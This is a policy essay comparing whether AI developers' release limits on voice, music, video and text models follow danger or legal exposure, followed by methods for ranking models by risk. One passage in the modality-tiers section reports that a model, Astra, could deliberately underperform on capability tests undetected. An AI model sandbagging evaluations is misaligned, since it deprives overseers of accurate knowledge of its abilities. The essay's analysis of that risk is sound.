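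A 2025 amendment extends California's rules beyond developers. From January 2027, large online platforms must let users see the origin data attached to a file, and sites that host downloadable models must not knowingly offer a generator that fails to add the required marks. The hosting rule targets one weakness of open weights, though users can still remove the marking code after downloading a model.

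China's measures, in force since September 2025, require labels on text just as they do on other formats. Written output from services such as chatbots needs a visible notice. Audio needs either a spoken notice or a rhythm that the accompanying national standard specifies as short-long, short-short, which is "AI" in Morse code. Users can ask for a version without the visible or audible notice if they accept responsibility for labelling it, and the service must keep a record of the request for at least six months.

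### Protection for people and for owners

Copyright can help the people who make creative work, but only through whoever owns the rights. Authors are receiving part of Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement. Musicians may benefit less from the record companies' settlements, and Tech Times reports that the American Federation of Musicians has sued Warner and Universal over the money. A freelance copywriter who loses clients to ChatGPT has no claim unless the model used a work that the copywriter owns, and any damages would be for the copying rather than the lost clients.

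Illinois's biometric law protects everyone, whether or not their voice has market value. Intimate-image laws also protect victims, even when someone else, often the photographer, owns the copyright in the original photograph.

People can also sue over harm from text under ordinary liability law. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a chatbot company, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of the case to proceed, and the two sides agreed to settle in January 2026. The parents of a 16-year-old have brought a similar case against OpenAI. Families in such cases have to show that a defect in the product or the company's carelessness contributed to a death. That is far harder than proving that a developer copied a registered book.

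The law is weakest, relative to the possible damage, on the most dangerous abilities of text models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including serious cyberattacks and biological weapons. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is less than the maximum statutory damages for infringing the copyright on seven songs.

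## Does caution follow risk or legal exposure? Comparing release decisions

Most release decisions make sense whether a developer wants to prevent harm or avoid lawsuits. The motives are easier to tell apart when the more dangerous product is not the one most likely to end up in court. A developer that feared only lawsuits would worry about record companies and largely ignore people who lose their savings to voice-cloning scams, while one that cared only about danger would have roughly the opposite priorities.

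### What each explanation predicts

Almost any decision can be made to fit a theory afterwards, so it helps to set out the predictions first.

| Comparison | If danger drives caution | If legal exposure drives caution |
|---|---|---|
| Same developer, different outputs | The output that could hurt people most has the tightest limits | The output whose owners or subjects are likeliest to sue has the tightest limits |
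| Same product, different places | The limits are the same everywhere | The limits change at a legal border |
| Before and after a legal threat | Little changes without new evidence of harm | The limits tighten soon after the threat |
| No limits at all | The possible harm is small | The victims have no good claim against the developer, even if the harm is large |

A case scores "risk" if danger alone would have led to the decision but legal exposure alone would not, and "law" if the reverse is true. It scores "both" if either would have been enough, and "neither" if something else, usually money, explains the decision better.

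Limits on copying are hard to score because copying a songwriter's tune harms the songwriter as well as breaking the law. They count as "law" here only if the developer protected owners known to sue but not others, introduced the limits after a legal threat, or gave copyright as the reason.

### Meta's music, voice and text models

In June 2023, Meta released its music generator, MusicGen, but withheld its speech generator, Voicebox. Risk and legal exposure both explain the difference well, risk slightly better. Of the two models, only Voicebox could convincingly copy a real person. Meta had also licensed the music used to train MusicGen, which removed the most obvious grounds for a lawsuit, but it had no similar protection against claims from people whose voices Voicebox might copy.

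Meta's text models make a more useful comparison. The Stack noted that Meta withheld Voicebox only a few months after giving researchers its LLaMA language models, and despite Mark Zuckerberg's commitment to open-source AI. Writers later sued Meta over the books it had used to train its text models, so LLaMA probably carried the greater copyright risk. Meta nevertheless withheld Voicebox, which was easier to use against a particular person, and this suggests that danger explains the decision better than legal exposure does. The evidence is weak, because somebody leaked LLaMA's weights soon after the release, which may have made Meta warier, although Meta still released MusicGen after the leak.

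Meta kept Voicebox private but was still sued over it. In May 2026, seven Illinois residents alleged that Meta had extracted voiceprints from hundreds of thousands of hours of speech to build several models, including Voicebox and Audiobox. Loevy's *Meta BIPA Complaint* (2026) describes the plaintiffs as journalists, audiobook narrators and voice performers. Because the allegations concern training, Meta could have faced them even if nobody outside the company had ever used the models. A developer worried mainly about claims like this would have to change its training data, because limiting access to the finished model wouldn't prevent them.

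### Stability AI's scraped pictures and donated music

Stability AI treated its training data differently depending on what the model produced. It released the image model Stable Diffusion in August 2022, and about a month later Harmonai, a group it funded, released the music model Dance Diffusion.

The image model learned from pictures collected across the web. The *STABILITY AI COPYRIGHT LAWSUIT ruling* (2024), from a case brought by artists, records their allegation that the datasets drew on five billion scraped images. In TechCrunch's *AI music generators could be a boon for artists*, project leader Zach Evans explained that Dance Diffusion's official versions used only music that was in the public domain, licensed under Creative Commons or donated by musicians. One donor, Jonathan Mann, had written a song every day for 5,000 days.

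The explanation that people usually quote, that copyrighted training data could lead to "legal issues", is not Stability's own. It comes from Weights & Biases' *Harmonai's Dance Diffusion, Open-Source AI Audio Generation Tool For Music Producers*, an article by a company that sells tools for training models. Evans gave his reasons at more length in an interview with the same company, Weights & Biases' *Harmonai, Dance Diffusion and The Audio Generation Revolution*, and he had several:

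- His team had no reliable way to show that a model hadn't memorised its training data, and a model that repeated copyrighted songs would be "bad legally" as well as "bad science".
- "Music copyright is something you don't want to go up against", he said, recalling how it had brought down the file-sharing service Napster.
- His friends were DJs and producers, and he didn't want to take away their last chance of earning money from music.

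Evans had experimented privately with electronic music that he was not prepared to use for a public model. His caution was therefore at least partly about release, and not only about what a model may be trained on.

The concern about memorisation applied equally to pictures. Researchers later recovered near-copies of training images from Stable Diffusion, which Stability had published without a comparable restriction on its data. The music model could also do much less harm. It made clips of about one and a half to three seconds, while people soon used the image model to make sexual pictures of real women. Stability was stricter about the safer of the two models, so this case counts as "law".

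Claire Evans, a musician in the band YACHT, drew the same conclusion at the time. She told TechCrunch that she had "no illusion" that Stability had chosen the music data for ethical reasons, and credited the strict enforcement of music copyright instead. That seems unfair to Zach Evans, whose concern for his friends sounds genuine, but probably right about the company. If Stability had believed in asking permission on principle, it would have asked photographers too. Instead, it defended its image training against Getty in 2024. Complete Music Update's *Stability files defence in important test case* (2024) reports that Stability argued the training had happened in the United States, beyond the reach of UK copyright law, and that pictures resembling Getty's were pastiche. Ed Newton-Rex, the company's head of generative audio, had by then resigned over its policy of training on copyrighted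 work, according to SiliconANGLE (2024).

Other music companies were cautious in the same way. Water & Music's *Why music AI companies are not flirting with copyright infringement*, from January 2023, draws on seven interviews with people building AI music tools. None of their companies had released a model trained on large amounts of unlicensed music, even though creating original training data could cost millions of dollars. The researchers called the founders' worry the "RIAA boogeyman", after the trade association for American record companies. But founders also said they were cautious because many of them were musicians themselves and because data that nobody else had would set their products apart.

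Fear of the record companies clearly had its limits, since Suno went on to train on millions of recordings from YouTube.

Stability AI now advertises its use of licensed data, and its *Meet Stable Audio 3.0, the model family built for artistic experimentation* describes a recent music model's training data as "fully licensed". The Decoder's *Stability AI launches Stable Audio 3.0 with up to six-minute tracks* adds that business customers get legal indemnity, meaning that Stability takes on some of their risk from lawsuits. With the copyright problem apparently resolved, Stability let people download most versions of the model. A licence settles the dispute over training, but it doesn't stop anyone from uploading 10,000 generated tracks to a streaming service.

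### Voice cloning stops at the Illinois border

xAI offers its Custom Voices service only in the United States "with the exception of Illinois", according to documentation it updated on 15 October 2026. A difference in risk doesn't explain the exclusion, because a voice clone made in Illinois is no more dangerous than one made in Indiana.

xAI gives no reason for the exception, and xAI's launch announcement doesn't mention Illinois at all. Any link to the state's biometric privacy law is therefore an inference. It is a strong one, because it is hard to think of another reason to leave out a single state in the middle of the country. xAI's consent check, which compares two recordings of a voice, may also count as taking a voiceprint under that law.

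Recent lawsuits show that the legal threat is real. Barnes & Thornburg's *The Voiceprint You Didn't Mean to Create* describes a proposed class action against Meta over voiceprints, in which a federal court refused to rule for the company without a trial. Musicians have filed similar claims against Suno, Google and the company behind Udio, according to ABA Journal's *Musicians in this state are suing AI companies under biometric privacy law*.

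The exclusion keeps out customers who could sue xAI, but it does little to protect people in Illinois from fraud, because a customer in Indiana can still clone a voice and call someone in Chicago.

xAI's protection against impersonation looks less strict. The company announced that nobody could clone a voice from a pre-existing recording, because the speaker has to read a phrase aloud first. But its documentation also describes how customers with an enterprise contract can create a voice by sending an audio file from their own software. The instructions require only the file and don't mention the phrase. xAI may check consent some other way, for example through the contract. Still, the written rule about Illinois is clearer than the one about consent, so this case scores "law".

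Meta had imposed a similar restriction in December 2023, when it closed its public demonstration of Audiobox to people in Illinois and Texas, according to VentureBeat's *Meta unveils Audiobox, an AI that clones voices and generates ambient sounds*. VentureBeat, not Meta, gave the explanation that state laws prohibit that kind of audio collection. This slightly overstates the law, because Illinois allows the collection of voiceprints with proper consent. But Meta had good reason to think about those two states in particular, because it had settled an Illinois case over face recognition for $650 million and Texas was suing it over the same technology.

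The demonstration also required each speaker to read a prompt that kept changing, a protection against impersonation that did not depend on the speaker's state. Meta's two limits therefore seem to have had different purposes. The changing prompt fits either explanation, while the exclusion of two states scores "law". (The demonstration itself had gone by February 2026, according to Meta.)

Limiting Custom Voices to the United States is weaker evidence that caution follows legal exposure than excluding Illinois is. Foreign laws could explain the limit, but so could a small team's decision to start with one market.

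### Sora 2 and its changing rules

When OpenAI launched Sora 2, a video model with an app for sharing clips, it required permission to show a real person but allowed users to show a cartoon character unless the character's owner had objected.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | OpenAI launched Sora 2 by invitation. Users needed consent to show recognisable public figures; owners of characters had to opt out |
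| 3 October 2025 | OpenAI promised owners control similar to the opt-in rule for real people |
| Mid-October 2025 | OpenAI tightened its limits on dead celebrities |
| December 2025 | Disney agreed to license more than 200 characters and invest $1 billion |
| 24 March 2026 | OpenAI announced that it would close Sora |
| 26 April 2026 | The app and website closed |
| 24 September 2026 | OpenAI's planned closing date for the API |

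OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* lists the use of people's likenesses without consent and misleading videos as risks. OpenAI restricted uploads of videos and of photorealistic pictures of people, and set stricter limits on content involving children. Those precautions fit the risks, but a celebrity whose face appears in an advertisement without permission can also sue, so the precautions count as following both risk and legal exposure.

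The rule for characters is harder to explain by either risk or legal exposure. A video of SpongeBob poses little danger, but it could easily lead to a lawsuit. Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, warned in CNBC's *AI Sam Altman and the Sora copyright gamble* (2025) that OpenAI was exposing itself to "quite a lot of copyright lawsuits". If fear of lawsuits had governed OpenAI's decisions, it would have blocked SpongeBob on the first day.

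OpenAI changed its mind within three days. By then, the app was full of characters from *South Park*, *Dragon Ball Z* and other programmes, and talent agencies and studios were telling clients to opt out, according to Cartoon Brew. Chief executive Sam Altman announced the new approach in a post that Cartoon Brew reprinted. He wrote that OpenAI had discussed the question at length before launch, so it must already have known about the legal risk, and the new factor was the reaction of companies able to act on it.

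Altman described the change as a response to feedback and didn't mention lawsuits. In the same post, he announced that OpenAI would try sharing revenue with owners who wanted users to generate their characters. Some of the clips were also in poor taste. eWeek's *OpenAI Is Going To Let Copyright Holders Opt Out of Sora 2* mentions one showing SpongeBob as a dictator giving a speech. None of this suggests that anyone learned anything new about danger in those three days. The case scores "law", although the hope of selling licences was probably also a motive, and the Disney agreement followed about two months later.

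Neither standard covered dead celebrities, and videos soon appeared of Michael Jackson, Martin Luther King Jr. and the children's television presenter Mister Rogers doing outlandish things. According to AP (2026), OpenAI cracked down "only after an outcry from family estates and an actors' union". Some American states give estates legal rights over a dead person's likeness, and the videos distressed relatives, so this change scores "both".

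### Why OpenAI closed Sora

OpenAI attributed the closure of its Sora video app to growing demand for computing power, rather than to caution. The spokesperson who gave this explanation in Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026) also said that the Sora team would work on simulating the physical world for robotics. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* describes OpenAI as short of chips and turning towards business customers as Anthropic and Google caught up.

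The timetable supports that account. According to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*, the company planned to keep the API running for almost five months after the app closed, which would be a strange response to an urgent danger. In October 2026, The Information's *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora* described the closure as part of a cutback on "side projects" that used a lot of computing power. OpenAI was in talks to pass Sora to a new film-technology company, according to 杨 (2026), in *消息称 OpenAI 计划“复活”Sora*, a Chinese summary of that report. OpenAI would not be looking for another company to sell the model if it thought the model too dangerous to offer. The terms were unsettled, and it wasn't clear whether the new company would get the model's weights.

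Legal pressure may have contributed indirectly. MacRumors' *OpenAI Discontinuing Sora AI Video App* (2026) suggests that the new restrictions reduced interest in the app, and an unpopular app is easier to close. The timing fits, since Engadget reports that new downloads fell by 32% between November and December. But novelty apps often lose popularity without any rule change, and nobody has separated the two effects. This comparison classifies the closure as following neither risk nor legal exposure.

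### Suno and Udio after their settlements

Udio made one of the clearest changes after legal pressure. When it settled with Universal in October 2025, it stopped users from downloading the songs they made. After users complained, it gave them 48 hours to download the songs they had already made. Udio planned to become a closed service where people could make and share music but not take it elsewhere.

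Suno's settlement with Warner a month later was milder. Suno announced that free users would no longer be able to download songs and that most paying users would have a monthly download limit. It also promised to replace its existing models with licensed ones during 2026, and has since begun training on licensed music.

The restrictions score "law" because the songs were no more dangerous after each settlement than before. They could still reduce a harm that has little to do with copying. People who can't download tracks will find it harder to upload thousands of them to Deezer, and record companies want fewer AI songs competing with their own. A private settlement can therefore limit societal disruption when that disruption also threatens a company with good lawyers, but freelance copywriters have had no equivalent protection.

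### Decisions that legal exposure explains poorly

OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2 for nine months, when hardly anyone had a plausible legal claim against it. People who believed a fake news story would have struggled to sue the model's maker, and a lawsuit over training data seemed unlikely at the time. Publicity and a wish to set a precedent may have mattered, but the decision followed risk more than legal exposure. The danger OpenAI expected in 2019 never materialised on a large scale.

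The cyber limits of 2026 are stronger evidence because they cost the developers more. Anthropic kept its Mythos-class models from most customers for four months, and OpenAI reserved Astra's most advanced hacking abilities for approved testers. A developer whose model helped a criminal shut down a hospital might well face lawsuits, but the victims would have to show that the developer was to blame for what the criminal did. That legal exposure is small, or at least very uncertain, compared with the billions at stake in copyright cases, so these limits also count as cases where caution followed risk.

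Jukebox fits the legal explanation badly in another way. OpenAI published the weights in 2020 even though it had trained the model on songs collected from the web. The model was too slow to do much damage, so releasing it with few precautions makes sense if caution follows risk. TechCrunch speculated that OpenAI chose a non-commercial licence because it foresaw legal trouble, but a licence is a very small precaution against the owners of more than a million songs. The case supports the risk explanation only weakly, since a company that hadn't thought much about either problem would probably have shown the same lack of caution.

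By 2024, OpenAI wouldn't let GPT-4o sing, although it had already released Jukebox, which could imitate singers. Between the two releases, record companies and publishers had begun to sue AI developers. OpenAI gave copyright as its reason for blocking music, so the ban counts as "law" in this comparison. Together, the two decisions suggest that legal exposure affects a developer's behaviour only once somebody seems ready to enforce the law, much as with Sora's cartoon characters.

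With text models, developers' caution has followed neither risk nor legal exposure. Anthropic launched new versions of Claude both before and after it settled a lawsuit brought by authors over its use of their books, and OpenAI did the same with ChatGPT during its own copyright cases. Neither company paused because freelance writers were losing work. The obvious reason is that text models are the core of both businesses.

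Anthropic's liability, however, came from books it had already taken from pirate sites, so withdrawing Claude would not have removed the claim, and income from Claude helped pay for the settlement. A company in that position could be very afraid of copyright law and still see no point in delaying its next model.

### The scores

| Case | Score | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Meta withheld Voicebox but published MusicGen | Both | Licensed music had already reduced the legal risk |
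| Meta withheld Voicebox but gave researchers LLaMA | Risk, weakly | LLaMA's leak may have changed Meta's approach |
| Meta closed the Audiobox demonstration to Illinois and Texas | Law | Meta did not explain it |
| Stability AI scraped images but used donated music | Law | Different teams; sympathy for musicians |
| xAI left Illinois out of Custom Voices | Law | xAI has not confirmed the reason |
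| OpenAI limited real people's likenesses in Sora 2 | Both | Some limits came only after complaints |
| OpenAI gave owners control of characters in Sora 2 | Law | It also wanted to sell licences |
| OpenAI closed Sora | Neither | New restrictions may have made the app less popular |
| Udio and Suno restricted downloads | Law | The settlements were also business deals |
| OpenAI stopped GPT-4o from singing | Law | The first trial was limited anyway |
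| OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages | Risk | Publicity and precedent |
| OpenAI and Anthropic limited hacking abilities | Risk | Victims of an attack might sue |
| OpenAI published Jukebox | Risk, weakly | It may simply not have considered the law |
| Text developers launched models during copyright cases | Neither | Delay would not have undone past copying |

In the table, six cases count toward "law" and four toward "risk", but these totals depend on which cases are included and how they are grouped. Counting Astra and Mythos separately would add one to "risk", and counting Udio and Suno separately would add one to "law".

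Comparing the kinds of limit is more informative than counting them. Legal exposure seems to have determined what music models were trained on, where a voice tool was available, and whether users could generate a famous character or save a song. Each of these limits applied to one part of a product. When developers in these cases withheld a whole model from the public or restricted access to its strongest abilities, danger was usually a better explanation. MusicLM is an exception, since Google withheld it partly over concern that it might misappropriate creative work.

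Output type explains these release decisions less well than it first appears to. Music accounts for three of the six "law" scores, probably because the music industry is organised and willing to sue, whereas the "risk" scores for text come mainly from concerns about fake news and hacking. Developers of text models also faced enormous legal exposure over books, but it barely slowed them.

### Missing cases and private reasons

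These are the cases that left a public trail, and some attracted attention because they looked legally motivated. A company that excludes Illinois is more noticeable than one that sells the same service there. Suppose one voice-cloning company in five would exclude Illinois if fear of liability shaped this market, and only one in a thousand would otherwise. One exclusion would then favour the legal explanation by 200 to 1. But each company that did sell in Illinois would reduce those odds by about a fifth, so 19 of them would bring the odds down to about 3 to 1. These numbers are invented because nobody has published a count of how many companies exclude Illinois and how many sell there.

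Decisions to take no precautions are even easier to miss. Most developers of open-weight video models mentioned few or no precautions against sexual deepfakes, although people had already used image models to make them. This fits the legal explanation well, since victims have good claims against whoever publishes a deepfake but weak ones against the model's developer. Small teams, a belief in openness or carelessness could also explain it.

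A "law" score doesn't mean that danger was irrelevant, because legislators often act after people get hurt. American regulators applied the rules on artificial voices to AI weeks after the fake Biden call, and the EU's ban on "nudification" tools followed the Grok episode. Even the Illinois law reflects a sensible concern about stolen voiceprints. A company that obeys such a law may be reducing a real danger without having thought about it. Conversely, a developer that limits voice cloning out of concern for victims also reduces its legal exposure. Timing can sometimes distinguish the two motives, as it did with Sora's characters, but not when the harm, the outcry and the legal threat all come in the same week.

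Knowing companies' private reasoning would settle more of these cases than comparing their products, but lawyers' advice is normally confidential. Zach Evans's remarks about Napster are valuable because he made them in a relaxed conversation about music software, not in a statement approved by a legal department. Lawsuits can reveal more of this reasoning. If the Illinois case against Meta reaches the stage where the plaintiffs can demand internal documents, the public may learn who decided to withhold Voicebox and whether anyone was discussing scam calls or biometric law at the time.

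## Ways to rank models by risk, and whether output type should count

A company deciding how cautious to be with its next release could rank its models by output type, by how capable they are in dangerous fields, by the specific things they let people do, or by who can get access to them. The same model can rank very differently depending on the method.

### Four bases for a ranking

A ranking by output type puts every voice model in one tier and every image model in another. A developer can apply it without running any tests.

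A ranking by capability threshold depends on the most a model can do in a dangerous field such as hacking. The developer has to test for this, and the same test applies whether the model produces text, images or speech.

Models can be ranked by function, meaning a particular use such as copying a named person's voice. Function can depend on the product's design as much as on the model's ability, as it did with Voice Engine's preset voices.

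A ranking by access depends on who can use the model and how. Ovadya and Whittlestone divide the release decision into what to release, when, and to whom. The developer of a voice model could publish a paper but not the weights, review the decision every two months, wait until somebody else has built the same thing, or give access only to people who have passed an audit. For systems that can impersonate people, Ovadya and Whittlestone suggest asking for the consent of the person being impersonated, adding a watermark, not trying to defeat detectors, and keeping a central record of everything the system alters. A developer can also limit what the model does, for instance by allowing it to work only with certain faces.

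Ovadya and Whittlestone also describe how biologists handle dangerous organisms. Safety levels for microorganisms range from 1, which allows work on an open bench, to 4, which covers Ebola and requires special clothing and an airlock. Laboratories don't assign every virus to level 4 just because Ebola belongs there, and it would be a similar mistake to put every voice model in the tier that suits a voice cloner.

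### Capability thresholds and the removal of persuasion

OpenAI and Google rank their most advanced models mainly by capability. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks a capability only if the risk meets five conditions:

- **Plausible:** there is an identifiable path from the capability to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** tests can follow the capability closely.
- **Severe:** it could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.
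- **Net new:** people could not do the same thing with the tools of 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** the harm is immediate, or nobody has a feasible way to put it right.

None of these conditions mentions output type. OpenAI tracks three areas under them: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research.

Persuasion was one of four risk categories in the beta version of OpenAI's framework. The company dropped it in April 2025, by which time its recent models had already reached "medium" on persuasion, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). OpenAI said that many of the problems need society-wide solutions and that persuasion did not fit its criteria. It said it would address the risk by restricting political campaigning with its tools and investigating misuse.

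OpenAI didn't specify which condition persuasion fails, but severity is an obvious candidate because its threshold is so high. A fraudster who takes $5,000 from each victim would have to succeed 40 million times to do $200 billion of damage. Dropping persuasion is defensible if the framework is only for catastrophes, and OpenAI has other policies for smaller harms. But the framework then can't rank a voice cloner against a preset voice, because neither comes close to the threshold.

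OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 brought the subject back as "harmful manipulation", which it lists among its systemic risks. It sets a much lower bar of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. OpenAI (2026) says this document explains how the company meets Californian and European rules, so legal requirements are the most likely reason for the difference. The framework has three risk tiers for hacking but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and prefers monitoring after release to testing beforehand.

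Google, by contrast, added manipulation to its thresholds in September 2025. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) describe the new threshold in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* as covering models that could systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. Google DeepMind (2026) randomly assigned people to an AI with explicit instructions to steer them, an AI without such instructions, or no AI, and measured both what they thought and what they did afterwards. Measuring both is better than measuring opinions alone, because the petition experiments found that changing attitudes and prompting action are different skills.

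Output type plays only a minor role in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). It is one of several characteristics, along with size and benchmark scores, that Google considers when deciding whether a new version of a model has changed enough to need another assessment. The thresholds also have a weakness, because the company itself judges whether it has met them. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the latest version, welcomes most of the changes but objects that outsiders still have little means to hold Google to account.

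Capability also doesn't determine risk by itself. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) point out that company frameworks set thresholds for what a model can do, not for the resulting harm, which also depends on who attacks, whom they attack and how the attack unfolds. To compare a voice cloner with a hacking tool, a developer needs to estimate the harm each could cause.

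### Calculating added risk

For each kind of harm, a simple estimate is:

added risk = (successful harmful uses with release − successful harmful uses without it) × severity × share not prevented or repaired

- **Successful harmful uses with release** are the cases per year in which someone gets past the developer's safeguards and carries out the harmful act.
- **Successful harmful uses without it** are the cases that would happen anyway, using other models, other output types or no AI at all.
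- **Severity** is the average damage per case, in a unit that is the same for every harm.
- **The share not prevented or repaired** is what remains after other people step in, as when a bank returns stolen money or a website removes a picture before anyone sees it.

Kapoor and colleagues ask for an assessment of the marginal risk of open models, which is the risk they add to what already exists. Their framework has six steps: identify the threat, establish the existing risk, establish the existing defences, look for evidence of added risk, consider how easily new defences could deal with it, and state the uncertainties and assumptions. When they applied the steps to seven studies of misuse, they found the analysis incomplete in six. They stress that the studies weren't necessarily wrong, but couldn't show on their own that open models had increased the risk.

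Their own conclusions show how quickly such an assessment can become outdated. In early 2024 they judged that open models added little risk in automated searches for software flaws, but by 2026 Astra had reached OpenAI's highest level for hacking. A ranking by output type would not have reflected the change, because the output was text both times.

Murray and colleagues calculate the number of successful attacks in a year by multiplying the number of attackers by the attempts each one makes and the chance that an attempt succeeds. Suppose that 100 criminal groups each make 8 attacks a year and 5% succeed, which gives 40 successful attacks. A new model then attracts 20 more groups and saves enough time for every group to make 10 attacks a year. With the same 5% success rate, there are now 60 successful attacks. A test of whether the model makes an attack more likely to succeed would have shown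 no increase in risk.

### Five invented models

All the numbers below are invented. One point of severity is harm as bad as one person losing $1,000. Each row covers one harm over one year. The developer hosts all five models.

| Model and harm | Uses with release | Uses without | Severity | Share left | Added risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text model with strong cyber ability: attacks on organisations | 60 | 40 | 10,000 | 50% | 100,000 |
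| Image editor that accepts photographs of real people: sexual images | 50,000 | 40,000 | 10 | 90% | 90,000 |
| Voice cloner: scams in a relative's voice | 5,000 | 2,000 | 5 | 80% | 12,000 |
| Preset voice: scams by callers posing as bank staff | 10,200 | 10,000 | 5 | 80% | 800 |
| Music generator: tracks for streaming fraud | 150,000 | 50,000 | 0.01 | 20% | 200 |

The preset voice has twice as many harmful uses as the voice cloner but one-fifteenth of the added risk, because criminals would have made nearly all the harmful calls without it. The music generator adds by far the most harmful uses but ranks last for added risk, because each fraudulent track generates about $10, most of which the streaming service withholds.

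The two voice models differ by a factor of 15, more than the factor of 7.5 between the voice cloner and the image editor, which produce different types of output. The gap between the voice models stays larger as long as the cloner adds more than about 2,120 scams a year.

Some differences between modalities are much larger, such as the factor of 500 between the text model and the music generator. But that gap comes from one function of the text model. A text model that could only polish emails would add no attacks on organisations, so it would score zero on the same harm.

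Suppose a developer put both voice models in one tier and gave the tier their average score, 6,400. That would overstate the preset voice's risk eightfold and understate the cloner's by almost half. A blind person might then wait months for a reading voice, and the cloner might be released with too few checks.

### Changing the assumptions

The text model's and the image editor's scores are so close that a small change in one estimate reverses their order. If a sexual image is as bad as losing $12,000 instead of $10,000, the image editor scores 108,000 and moves into first place. The order changes at about $11,100, and nobody can measure the harm of such an image that precisely, so a developer should treat the two models as equally urgent.

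The ratio between the two voice models' scores is less sensitive to such assumptions, because both models have the same severity and share left. Doubling the severity of a scam doubles both scores and leaves the ratio at 15. To close the gap, the developer would have to change what the cloner allows. If a good consent check cut scams with the cloner from 5,000 to 2,200, the cloner would add 800 points, the same as the preset voice.

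Publishing the weights would have the opposite effect, because users could skip the consent check. If that raised the number of scams to 11,000, the cloner would add 36,000 points, three times its score as a hosted model. A ranking therefore can't rely on function alone either, because the same ability to copy a voice can add 800, 12,000 or 36,000 points, depending on the safeguards and who controls them.

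The "without" column can change too. If a rival publishes an equally good cloner, scams rise to 5,000 whether or not the developer releases its own, so the developer's release adds none. This reasoning is fair for one company's choice but is a poor guide for a whole industry. If two companies are about to release the same cloner, each can argue that the other's release makes its own harmless, yet together they add 3,000 scams.

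Developers' policies allow for this argument. Google considers whether other public models have similar abilities and weaker safeguards. OpenAI can relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without them, but only if it says so publicly, judges that the overall risk won't meaningfully rise, and stays more protective than the rival. The last condition is a useful limit, because two companies can't each be more protective than the other.

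### What the calculation leaves out

The formula leaves out benefits. The voice cloner may give patients back their own voices, and the cyber model may help a hospital find flaws before a criminal does. Fixing those flaws would lower the count of successful attacks, but the formula has no place for a restored voice. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework also has no way to weigh benefits against risks or to account for what is lost by not releasing a model. Google's framework lets the company accept weaker security for a model's weights if it judges that the benefits of publishing them outweigh the risks, but it gives no method for comparing the two.

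Restricting a model has drawbacks besides the loss of its uses. Ovadya and Whittlestone warn that restrictions can concentrate power in a few research groups and alarm the public by making advances look more threatening than they are. Neither effect can be attributed to a single model, so assessing models one at a time will always miss both.

A single score also hides uncertainty. If the cyber model could add between 2 and 100 successful attacks, its score could range from 10,000 to 500,000 and its rank from third to first. Murray and colleagues therefore ask experts for a best guess and a plausible range for each number. A computer then draws thousands of combinations from those ranges to show the spread of results.

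Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, tried this on nine types of cyberattack and estimated that the AI systems of the time increased the risk in seven. Experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about the chance that an attack would succeed. The researchers advise against basing decisions on their exact figures for now. They published the figures partly so that other experts could see exactly where they disagree, which is probably the best use of the invented table too.

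Rare disasters need separate treatment. The cyber model's severity figure, $10 million per attack, is an average for ordinary attacks. If releasing the model also carried a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of an attack that did $100 billion of lasting damage, its score would rise by 100,000 points, which would double it. Murray and colleagues accept that their method probably underestimates risk when a few extreme events cause most of the damage, and they recommend modelling those events separately.

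The table covers only one year, so it understates the harm that open weights can do. If the developer of the hosted image editor blocked photographs of real people after three months, the harm would stop at about 22,500 points. If it had published the weights, the harm could continue at 90,000 points a year. Other companies' models would eventually catch up and make this one less important, but by then the technology would be easier for everyone to misuse. Ovadya and Whittlestone call this an access ratchet, because people rarely lose access to a technology once they have it.

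### The case for modality tiers

All of this takes time, money and data that many developers don't have. A three-person team with a new voice model can't hire nine security experts, but it knows that its model produces speech. Websites that host other people's models, journalists and regulators can also tell this without the developer's help.

A developer also can't hide what type of output its model produces, such as video, and neither can the model. Capability tests, by contrast, depend on honest and competent testers, and increasingly on the model itself, since OpenAI found that Astra could deliberately underperform without being caught.

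Tiers are most useful before anyone has tested a model. Suppose a hosting site receives 100 new voice models, and 30 of them can clone a voice from a recording. If the site holds all 100 for a week while it checks them, it delays 70 harmless models. If it publishes them all immediately, the 30 that can clone voices will stay in circulation permanently. A short delay for every voice model is reasonable in that situation, provided that the site quickly moves models that can't copy anyone out of the tier.

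Output type can also tell a developer which tests to run, and the results can then determine how cautious to be.

### Objections to modality tiers

Multimodal models are hard to place in any tier. If a model belonged to the tier of its riskiest output, Google would have had to delay all of Gemini Omni Flash, not just its speech editing. As more models produce several types of output, most would end up in the top tier, and the tiers would no longer distinguish between them.

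Tiers also don't account for criminals who switch to another output type. In the table, the 2,000 scams that would happen without the voice cloner include some that the same criminals would commit by text message. If 1,000 of them are text scams, a developer that looked only at phone calls would subtract 1,000 instead of 2,000 and estimate that the cloner adds 4,000 scams instead of 3,000. Developers that judge each output type separately will tend to make this error and overestimate the benefit of restricting any one type.

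The most serious objection to tiers based on realism is that they tend to put text at the bottom, because text can't reproduce a person's face or voice. Yet the text model comes first in the invented table, and real developers have placed some of their tightest recent limits on models that write code. A company could avoid this problem by putting text in the top tier, but then it would have to treat a tool that corrects spelling like one that breaks into hospital computers. Splitting text into code and prose helps a little, but most code is harmless, and prose can do harm too, as in a fraudulent email.

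### Harms to different people

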